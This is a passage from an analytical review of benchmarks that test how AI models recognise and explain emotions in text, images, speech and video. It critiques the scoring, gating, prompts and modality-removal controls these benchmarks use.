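VideoChat-Flash scores 4.3 on arousal, and GPT-5.2 scores 70.3. If VideoChat-Flash's remarks on arousal were as close to the references as GPT-5.2's, it made such remarks in at most about 6% of its answers. It probably replied with little more than a label most of the time. If so, it failed to follow the instruction to explain, but that doesn't show what it would have written if the evaluator had asked, "Who does this person hold responsible?"

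The newer closed models may also score lower on some dimensions because they write shorter answers. GPT-5.6-Luna matches GPT-5.2 on arousal and nearly matches it on goal congruence, which most explanations of an emotion mention. It falls 10 to 14 points behind on coping, accountability and action tendency, which a short explanation can easily leave out. Gemini-3.6-Flash has the highest arousal score of the existing models but scores below 31 on four other dimensions.

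The specialised emotion models had even less chance to cover the six dimensions, because Li and colleagues kept the prompt from each model's original paper. SECap, which describes emotion in speech, was prompted for a single sentence and scored 12.3 on appraisal.

Evaluators could avoid the problem by asking a separate question about each dimension, or by publishing coverage and similarity as two numbers.

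### A score that rewards a house style

CogEmo-MoE has an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on 38,532 paragraphs from the pipeline that produced the references, so it learned to cover all six dimensions in the usual order and wording. It leads GPT-5.2 by 4 points on goal congruence, but by 21 on coping and 19 on action tendency.

In 58% of the training paragraphs for neutral clips, the passage on coping mentions "clear articulation", apparently because GPT-5.4 took clear speech as a sign that the person could manage the situation. Few people would explain someone's feelings that way, but a model that has learned to do so will be closer to the references than one that gives a better reason in other words.

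Li and colleagues also tested CogEmo-MoE with part of its input removed. It had the transcript in all three conditions.

| Input besides the transcript | Clips with the right emotion | Accuracy (%) | Appraisal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 641 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| Pictures only | 632 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| Both | 720 | 71.4 | 70.6 |

With both inputs, the model gets about 80 to 90 more clips right, but its appraisal score rises by only about half a point. Even if the whole rise came from those clips, their scores would have risen by an average of only 5 to 7 points.

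This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model works out the appraisals and then derives the emotion from them. Appraisals and emotions are closely linked in the training paragraphs. When Li and colleagues removed the sentences stating the emotion, a text classifier could still recover it from the rest of the paragraph 92% of the time. If CogEmo-MoE's appraisals stayed the same when its emotion labels improved, they can't have caused the improvement. If the appraisals did change, the score barely reflected the change.

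Similarity between embeddings may also miss a reversed judgement, since "high arousal" and "low arousal" are close in wording and topic. This reversal occurs in one of the published cases, where a woman testifies in court about someone who comforted her. The reference describes a tightened jaw, high activation and fear. CogEmo-MoE describes a relaxed face and low arousal, but also answers "fear". The researchers' summary lists high arousal among the dimensions the model identified correctly, but the case is a better example of a right label with a wrong explanation.

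For the apologising woman, CogEmo-MoE's answer matches the reference word for word for more than 50 words. The test clips seem to be absent from the training data, because one training stage used 114,587 of the 115,595 source clips, leaving out exactly 1,008. But a very similar clip may have remained in the training data, or the paper may contain the wrong text.

Training on appraisals may still help a model recognise emotions, but any benefit is small. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same type of model on either appraisal paragraphs or ordinary emotion descriptions of the same clips. The model trained on appraisals averaged 69.95 over nine recognition datasets, compared with 68.91 for the other. It did better on five datasets and worse on four.

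### Typical errors in AICA-Bench

*AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined the kinds of mistakes models make, testing 23 vision-language models on 8,086 images from nine datasets. In one task, the model chooses the emotion that a person expresses or that the image evokes. In another, it explains why the image evokes a given emotion. In a third, it writes a short description of the image in the tone of a given emotion.

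When models chose the wrong emotion, they usually still chose one that was correctly positive or negative. She et al. classify 72.25% of the errors as errors of intensity and 27.75% as errors of polarity, such as confusing awe with disgust. The most common confusions include amusement with contentment, a calmer emotion (10.4%), and amusement with excitement, a stronger one (9.7%).

"Intensity" is a loose name for the larger group. The two groups add up to 100%, and the larger one appears to contain every confusion between two positive or two negative emotions. Mistaking fear for anger would count, although both are intense. Many of these errors may also be matters of opinion, since Bhattacharyya and Wang's raters were more willing to accept both labels in such cases.

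She and colleagues trained a model to score the explanations, using human ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge. The median score was about 4.1 for how well an explanation fit the emotion and about 3.0 for descriptive detail. The models being tested tended to write explanations that would suit many images, without mentioning the particular light, texture or interaction that made a given image sad or frightening.

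The high score for fitting the emotion is not surprising, because the question includes the emotion. Some questions also include the reason. One question is why sadness might be associated with a dog "lying down with a chain around its neck", which a model could answer well without the picture.

She and colleagues also report that reasoning scores are consistently higher than recognition scores, and infer that models rely more on linguistic knowledge than on visual input. But the two scores are on different scales. Recognition is scored with a weighted F1, which can fall to 0, while reasoning is rated from 1 to 5 and the researchers divide the rating by 5, so the worst possible answer gets 20%. The table uses (rating − 1) / 4 instead, so that the lowest rating becomes 0.

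| Model | Recognition | Reasoning, published | Reasoning, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 79.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 41.8 | 73.6 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 |

The advantage of reasoning almost disappears for LLaVA-OneVision and reverses for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It remains large for LLaVA-1.6-13B, which evidently writes convincing reasons for emotions it often can't identify on its own. Even after rescaling, a rating and an F1 score measure different things.

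### Asking the person who felt it

EIBench, CogEmo-Bench and AICA-Bench all rely on outsiders, or models, to decide why someone felt an emotion. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked the people themselves. They collected 1,000 written accounts of recent emotional events, and each writer explained how they had evaluated the event, rated it on 22 scales and chose the emotions they had felt. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read the story and tried to infer the writer's evaluation, ratings and emotions.

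This design compares models fairly with human observers, because the observers also have to work from the story alone. The strongest of the six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or beat the observers on some tasks but did worse at explaining the appraisals and recognising positive emotions. Sun and colleagues scored the explanations with measures of text similarity such as BERTScore, so the models' shortfall in explaining appraisals is less certain than it would be with human grading.

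They also tested whether appraisals affect the emotion a model predicts. They picked events that the writer and an observer had rated on opposite sides of a scale, for instance when one thought the event was controllable and the other did not. They gave the model the story with the writer's reasoning and then with the observer's. If the model used the reasoning, its prediction should have moved in the same direction as the human ratings. Models that predicted emotions well did not always do this, which suggests that some of them infer the usual emotion directly from the type of event.

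For video, TRACE-Bench comes closest to testing the whole process. Li and colleagues wrote 3,746 questions about 646 clips, covering what causes an emotion, how the person controls its display and how it affects others. In one clip, a customer tells a shop employee that he is going to steal a pair of shoes, and the employee stays friendly. To explain the employee's anxiety, a model has to consider what the theft means for him and not rely on his friendly manner. Models often mistook displayed behaviour for real feeling, and in long explanations they added plausible events that were not in the video. People did substantially better on matched questions.

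These tests show that models can usually give a cause that fits an emotion. They are less reliable at identifying why a particular person feels it, and can get this wrong even when they name the emotion correctly. The best evidence for this weakness comes from CAREBench and TRACE-Bench, which compare models with people. The gaps in EIBench, CogEmo-Bench and AICA-Bench are weaker evidence because their size depends too much on the reference answers and the scoring.

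First-person references are affordable for written stories. CAREBench paid £4.20 for each writer's account and £1.68 for each observer, or £12.60 for a story with five observers. A test designer working with images could ask people to explain their own posts and then change only the captions. For example, a photograph of someone in tears might have the caption "Finally got my acceptance letter!" If the caption becomes "Got my acceptance letter. Now I have to tell Mum I'm leaving", a model that reasons from the person's situation should give a different emotion and a different explanation.

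## Finding out whether the failure lies in seeing or in reasoning

A model shown the acceptance-letter post might explain the tears by saying that a university has turned the person down. It may have missed something in the picture, such as a smile, or it may have picked up every detail and still connected tears with bad news. The wording of the prompt may also have caused the error. The cognition score falls by the same amount in each case, but a developer would need a different fix for each.

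### What a gate removes

EmoBench-Reddit's gated evaluation is meant to rule out perception errors before it scores cognition. It counts a model's cognition answers only on posts where the model got all four perception questions right.

On sad posts, GPT-5 scored 97% on colour, 88% on whether an object is present, 93% on where it is and 72% on the description. If its errors on the four questions are independent, the share of posts that pass the gate is:

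0.97 × 0.88 × 0.93 × 0.72 ≈ 0.57

Li and colleagues describe the four categories as equal in size, which would mean about 88 sad posts. GPT-5 would pass about 50 of them if its errors were independent. They may not be, but GPT-5 still can't pass more than 72% of the posts, because it fails the description on the rest. It must pass at least 50%, because its four failure rates add up to 50%.

The table gives the same estimate for five of the nine models.

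| Model | Sad posts that pass | Number out of 88 | Deep-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 50 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 49 | 67% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 38% | 34 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 29 | 60% |
| DeepSeek VL-7B | 9% | 8 | 50% |

If Li and colleagues applied the gate to these scores, DeepSeek VL-7B's 50% is about four of eight posts, and GLM-4V-Plus's 76% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

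Each model's score also comes from a different set of posts, which can favour a model that sees badly. Suppose 50 posts have plain pictures and 50 have cluttered ones. Two models reason equally well, each answering 80% of the cognition questions correctly on plain posts and 50% on cluttered ones. Model A passes the gate on all 100 posts and scores 65%. Model B passes on the 50 plain posts but on only 10 of the cluttered ones, so it scores (40 + 5) / 60 = 75%. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models only on posts that all of them passed, or by counting a failed gate as a wrong answer, which would give A 65% and B 45%.

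Gating can't test the belief behind it either, that perception is the foundation of cognition. Li and colleagues say their results confirm this, but to check it they would need to know how models do on the cognition questions after failing the perception questions, and gating discards those answers.

Passing the gate also does not show that a model detected the person's expression. The description question might test this, but only if the reference description mentions the expression and the grader gives it enough weight. A single question about whether the person is crying would be a better gate.

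### Keeping the answers that a gate discards

An evaluator can ask a perception question and a reasoning question about every item, then count the four possible combinations of right and wrong answers. In an invented example, a model answers two four-option questions about each of 200 photographs, one about the person's expression and one about the cause of the emotion.

| | Cause right | Cause wrong | Total |
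|---|---|---|---|
| Expression right | 99 | 51 | 150 |
| Expression wrong | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The model scores 75% on perception and 55% on cognition. With a gate, which counts only the 150 items where the model read the expression correctly, its cognition score would be 99 / 150 = 66%. When the model misreads the expression, it finds the cause 22% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, so finding the cause seems to require the expression.

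The model also misread the expression in 39 of the 90 photographs where it gave the wrong cause, and read it correctly in the other 51. If a developer fixed every misread expression, and the model then did as well on those 50 photographs as on the other 150, the cognition score would rise from 55% to 66%. The remaining 34 points would have to come from better reasoning, a better prompt or better reference answers.

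The estimate of 66% could be too high, because photographs with unclear expressions may be harder in other ways too. Lucky guesses, however, lower the estimate. A model that knew 133 of the expressions and guessed the other 67 would get about 17 of those right, for a total of 150. Leaving out those 17 lucky guesses would raise the estimate to about 71%.

A model that identifies an expression correctly may still not use it when explaining the cause of the emotion. Rha, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Attend First*, describe "reasoning drift", in which a model gradually comes to rely on its own text instead of the picture or sound. Such a model could mention a smile in its first sentence and end with an explanation that ignores it. To find out what an answer depends on, an evaluator has to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

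### Replacing the picture with a description

One such change is to give the model a correct written description in place of the picture and ask the same cognition question.

| With the picture | With the description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model misses something in the picture, or reasons less about pictures than about text |
| Wrong | Wrong | The reasoning, the prompt or the reference answer is at fault |
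| Right | Wrong | The description leaves out something useful |

It is hard to write the description without giving away part of the answer. "Tears of joy" names the emotion. Even "a person with tears on their cheeks holds a letter" gives away some of the reasoning, because the writer has picked out the two details that matter from a picture that may also show furniture, clothes and a window. The description gives less away if the writer lists everything in the picture and hasn't seen the cognition question.

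The clearest use of this control comes from general visual reasoning. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), four sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL wrote captions for the pictures, and a text-only model answered the questions from the captions. With captions from the two largest versions, the text-only model got more than 75% right. The remaining errors may come from mistakes in the captions, so a person has to check the captions before attributing those errors to reasoning.

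*Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (2025) ran a similar test on sarcasm, but gave the models a description of the scene along with the visual material. Removing the description lowered GPT-4V's F1 score from 86.7 to 80.2. GPT-4V still had the visual material, so it apparently failed to find or use some of the information that the description had supplied.

A model that does better with text than with a picture may still have seen the picture correctly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) presented the same problems as ordinary text and as images of text. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer when the problem was text, but only 32 when it was an image. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors with images and 11.1% with text. The model was often skipping the working, and training it to write out its reasoning for images closed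 much of the gap. An evaluator who tests a model with both images and descriptions should therefore ask for written reasoning in both conditions and compare the lengths of the answers.

### Removing the picture

If a model does just as well on a question without the picture, its mistakes on that question are weak evidence of how well it sees. In the sarcasm test, GPT-4V's F1 score fell from 86.7 to 77.9 without the visual material and to 61.1 without the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost even more than GPT-4V without the text.

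Many emotion datasets depend on words to a similar degree. *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025) trained classifiers (not language models) on different combinations of inputs from two conversation datasets. One is MELD, the *Friends* dataset that HitEmotion uses in its middle tier. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Input | MELD | IEMOCAP |
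|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 42.3 | 52.1 |
| Words | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| Words and voice | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| Words, voice and pictures | 64.8 | 74.3 |

Pictures added only 2.3 points on MELD and 1.4 on IEMOCAP when the classifier already had the words and the voice. Without pictures, CogEmo-MoE, the model trained for CogEmo-Bench, lost about 8 points of emotion accuracy, but its appraisal score hardly changed.

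Low scores from pictures alone don't prove that faces carry little information. The paper suggests that the frames its system extracted may have missed the peaks of the facial expressions. A model can't see a smile that falls between two frames, so some apparent failures of perception come from how the evaluator sampled the video.

The way an evaluator removes the picture also affects the score. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) compared three ways of removing it on a task about possessive words. GPT-4o scored 70% with no image, 63% with an empty one and 27% with an unrelated one. Llama 4 Scout's score instead rose from 39% with no image to 48% with an unrelated one. InternVL2.5-4B scored exactly 0% with no image, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a lack of knowledge, so evaluators should count refusals and unreadable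 answers separately. An unrelated picture adds false evidence as well as removing the true evidence, so no image or an empty one is the better control.

### Changing only the caption

An evaluator can also keep the picture and change the caption so that the right answer changes. A model that relies on the picture alone will give the same answer both times and get one of the two wrong.

*NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali and English test of whether a caption belongs with its picture, uses this design and also shows its weakness. Each picture appears with both a matching and a misleading caption. As intended, models given only the pictures did no better than chance, scoring between 33% and 50%. But a model given only the captions scored 94.65%, slightly more than the 94.56% of a model given both, so the misleading captions could be identified from their wording alone. Swapping the test pictures or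 turning them black confirmed that the trained model didn't depend on them.

Emotion tests could easily have the same fault. If the acceptance-letter caption also mentions having to tell Mum, a model can probably infer the sadness without the photograph. Changing the caption this way tests whether the model uses the caption, but not whether it combines the caption with the photograph.

To test that, the designer has to change both. In this invented example, the model decides whether the author is sincere or joking.

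| | "What a lovely day for a picnic" | "What a miserable day for a picnic" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of sunshine | Sincere | Joking |
| Picture of heavy rain | Joking | Sincere |

Every picture and every caption appears once with each answer, so a model that uses only the picture or only the caption scores 50%. The design also helps locate the fault. If the model names the weather correctly in both pictures but always answers "sincere", it recognizes the rain but doesn't use it to judge the caption.

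### When words, voice and face disagree

Speech and video allow the same kind of test, because a speaker's voice or face can contradict the words. The main difficulty is finding clips where this happens. For *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang and colleagues first used restricted versions of their own model to pick out clips with misleading words. A text-only model with 7 billion parameters then got 45% of the English candidates right from the transcripts, so the words in many of them did not mislead a capable text model.

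Wang and colleagues tightened the automatic screening and had three people check each clip. The annotators judged the sentiment from the transcript alone, from the muted video and from the full clip. They also recorded whether the words, the voice, the face or a mixture was decisive, and whether the clip was ambiguous. A clip stayed in the misleading-words set only if most annotators agreed on four points: the transcript suggested the wrong sentiment, the full clip matched the label, something besides the words was decisive, and the clip was not ambiguous. The checks took about 50 seconds per clip.

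The vision-language models that did much worse on these clips once they had a transcript could still see the faces, but they gave the words too much weight when combining the two.

Other conflict tests suggest further precautions. *EmoMM* (2026) has separate sets in which the inputs agree, conflict or are partly missing, because a model might handle missing evidence and evidence for the wrong answer differently. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) divides its conflicting clips into those where the video matches the true emotion and those where the sound does. Without both kinds, a model that always relies on the face could appear to resolve conflicts well. The paper links this bias partly to how models represent their input, since one channel can take up far more tokens (the units a model processes) than another.

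The order of the inputs may also matter. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) tests audio models on contradictory facts instead of emotions, and presents each pair of text and audio inputs in both orders. A model with no preference would follow each input half the time, but these models strongly favoured the text.

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) warns against using one model for the text-only condition and another for text with sound, as researchers often do. If the scores differ, the cause could be the sound or the choice of model. Running the same model in both conditions avoids this problem. The paper also notes that people find it hard to judge whether words and voice conflict, so a test set of such conflicts needs human scores before anyone treats a model's errors on it as a weakness particular to the model.

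### When the prompt is at fault

All these controls depend on the model understanding what the evaluator wants. Luo and colleagues tested this assumption on HitEmotion by adding prompts based on theory of mind. The prompt for the lowest tier has four steps: note the observable cues, infer the feeling behind them, take the person's perspective, and match the result to one of the allowed labels. Prompts for the highest tier add questions about causes and about how other people will interpret what someone says.

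The table shows by how many points these prompts changed each model's average score in each tier. The averages are based on the scores rather than the published gains, because the published gains for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on opinion videos are each 3 points too high.

| Model | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.5 | +4.7 | +8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.9 | +4.8 | +7.1 |
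| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.1 | +5.5 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +7.1 | +6.4 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | −1.4 | −1.1 | +9.9 |
| AffectGPT | −10.4 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | −5.6 | −9.1 | −1.0 |

The four closed models gain most above the lowest tier, which suggests that the original prompts partly caused their low cognition scores. Luo and colleagues found that prompts with a theory-of-mind structure also worked better than a plain instruction to think step by step, so the benefit does not come only from writing more.

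The larger gains in the highest tier come mainly from three tasks that require a written explanation of an emotion, of laughter, or of a change of sentiment in a conversation. GPT-4o gained between 10 and 17 points on each. It gained an average of 4.0 points on the other three tasks in that tier, close to its 3.5 in the lowest tier. The other closed models show the same pattern. The prompts may have improved the models' reasoning about causes, but they also specified what to cover, which helps when a grader compares a written answer with a reference.

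Some of the weaker models' changes in accuracy have little to do with understanding. VideoLLaMA3-7B rose from 37.6% to 48.9% on sarcasm, a task with two options. A model would get that new accuracy, and the same weighted F1 score of 32.1, by giving the same answer for every clip. Emotion-LLaMA fell from 57.9% to 50.0% on humour, and its scores also fit a single repeated answer.

Prompts can affect perception scores just as strongly. On a three-option task about the sentiment shown by faces, the theory-of-mind prompt lowered AffectGPT's score from 66.7% to 40.1% and raised Emotion-LLaMA's from 33.1% to 60.3% on the same clips. An evaluator using only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that Emotion-LLaMA couldn't read faces at all, since it scored no better than guessing, while the theory-of-mind prompt would have raised doubts about AffectGPT instead. A low perception score is evidence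 of poor seeing only if it stays low under several reasonable prompts.

### Where perception is the weaker part

Most papers on tiered tests look for the weakness in the cognition tier. But most models score lower on recognition than on reasoning in MME-Emotion, which suggests that the weakness can lie in perception instead. Two other tests report this directly.

In FACET, the text-only test by Lv and colleagues, recognising a hidden emotion belongs to the perception tier. All nine models score lowest on this task among the five objective scores in English. GPT-5 gets 31.9% on hidden emotions but 57.2% on social adequacy, a cognition task. The table shows GPT-5's scores and the nine-model averages, in per cent.

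| Task | Tier | GPT-5, English | Nine models, English | Nine models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotion | Perception | 60.3 | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| Hidden emotion | Perception | 31.9 | 29.2 | 47.4 |
| Emotion prediction | Cognition | 55.0 | 43.1 | 48.5 |
| Social adequacy | Cognition | 57.2 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Crisis recognition | Cognition | 64.4 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the hidden emotion and emotion prediction tasks, because both use the same list of 62 emotions. Crisis recognition has only five levels, so a guess is more likely to be right. In English, the models score 14 points lower on hidden emotion than on emotion prediction, but in Chinese the difference is only 1 point.

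Lv and colleagues call hidden emotion a universal bottleneck. The Chinese scores don't support that, since hidden emotion is the lowest score for only four of the nine models. FACET has the same items in Chinese and English. The average score for hidden emotion is 18 points lower in English, while the average for social adequacy is the same. The English versions may have lost some hints to the emotion, or the models may handle indirect speech better in Chinese.

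One typical error involves an exchange in which a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", mistaking restrained resistance for hurt, but the reference answer is aversion or dissatisfaction. The example involves no seeing or hearing. The model has to infer what the speaker means from the situation, which many other tests would count as cognition. FACET therefore shows that a perception tier can be the harder one, but it can't show whether models see badly.

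*EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering the question by comparing a model's textbook knowledge about emotions with its judgements about real material. The test pairs each correct statement with an altered one. For example, the textbook defines anxiety as a general expectation that something bad might happen, and the altered version replaces "something bad" with "something good". The model earns credit only if it accepts the correct statement and rejects the altered one, so guessing yields 25%. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

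| Material | Pairs right | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements | 75.5% | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 56.7% | 0.42 |
| Written reviews | 49.0% | 0.32 |
| Short videos | 30.8% | 0.08 |
| Speech | 24.5% | −0.01 |
| Long videos | 20.9% | −0.05 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that models are better at emotional knowledge than at perception. The scores support this, but errors in seeing can't be the whole explanation. Gemini scores 27 points lower on reviews than on textbook statements, although both are text, and it does at least as well on photographs as on reviews. On the reviews, it accepts 96% of the correct statements but rejects only 51% of the altered ones. Some of the alterations change only the strength of a feeling, such as "very negative" to "slightly negative".

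The speech score also depends heavily on the format. EmotionHallucer's speech clips come from RAVDESS, and on HitEmotion the same Gemini model picked the right emotion for RAVDESS speech 65% of the time from eight options. HitEmotion included video of the speaker, while EmotionHallucer used sound alone and also asked about the strength of the emotion. Gemini's chance-level score on EmotionHallucer therefore doesn't mean it can't recognise acted emotions.

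Knowing a definition is also different from working out why a particular person is upset, so the comparison with textbook knowledge doesn't show that models reason better than they perceive. Two types of altered statement could test this. In one, the cues are right but the emotion inferred from them is wrong. In the other, a cue is missing, misread or invented. If a model accepted many statements of the first type but few of the second, the fault would lie in its reasoning. Readers can't make this comparison because the result tables sort scores by type of material.

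Xing and colleagues also tried to improve perception with a prompt. It has the model list what it can see or hear, including faces, postures and tones of voice, then answer, explain its answer and answer again. On the perception questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33.4% to 37.8%. Emotion-LLaMA improved most, from 9.7% to 26.0%, but only reached the level of guessing. Its gain came mainly from correcting its tendency to answer yes to most statements, whether true or false.
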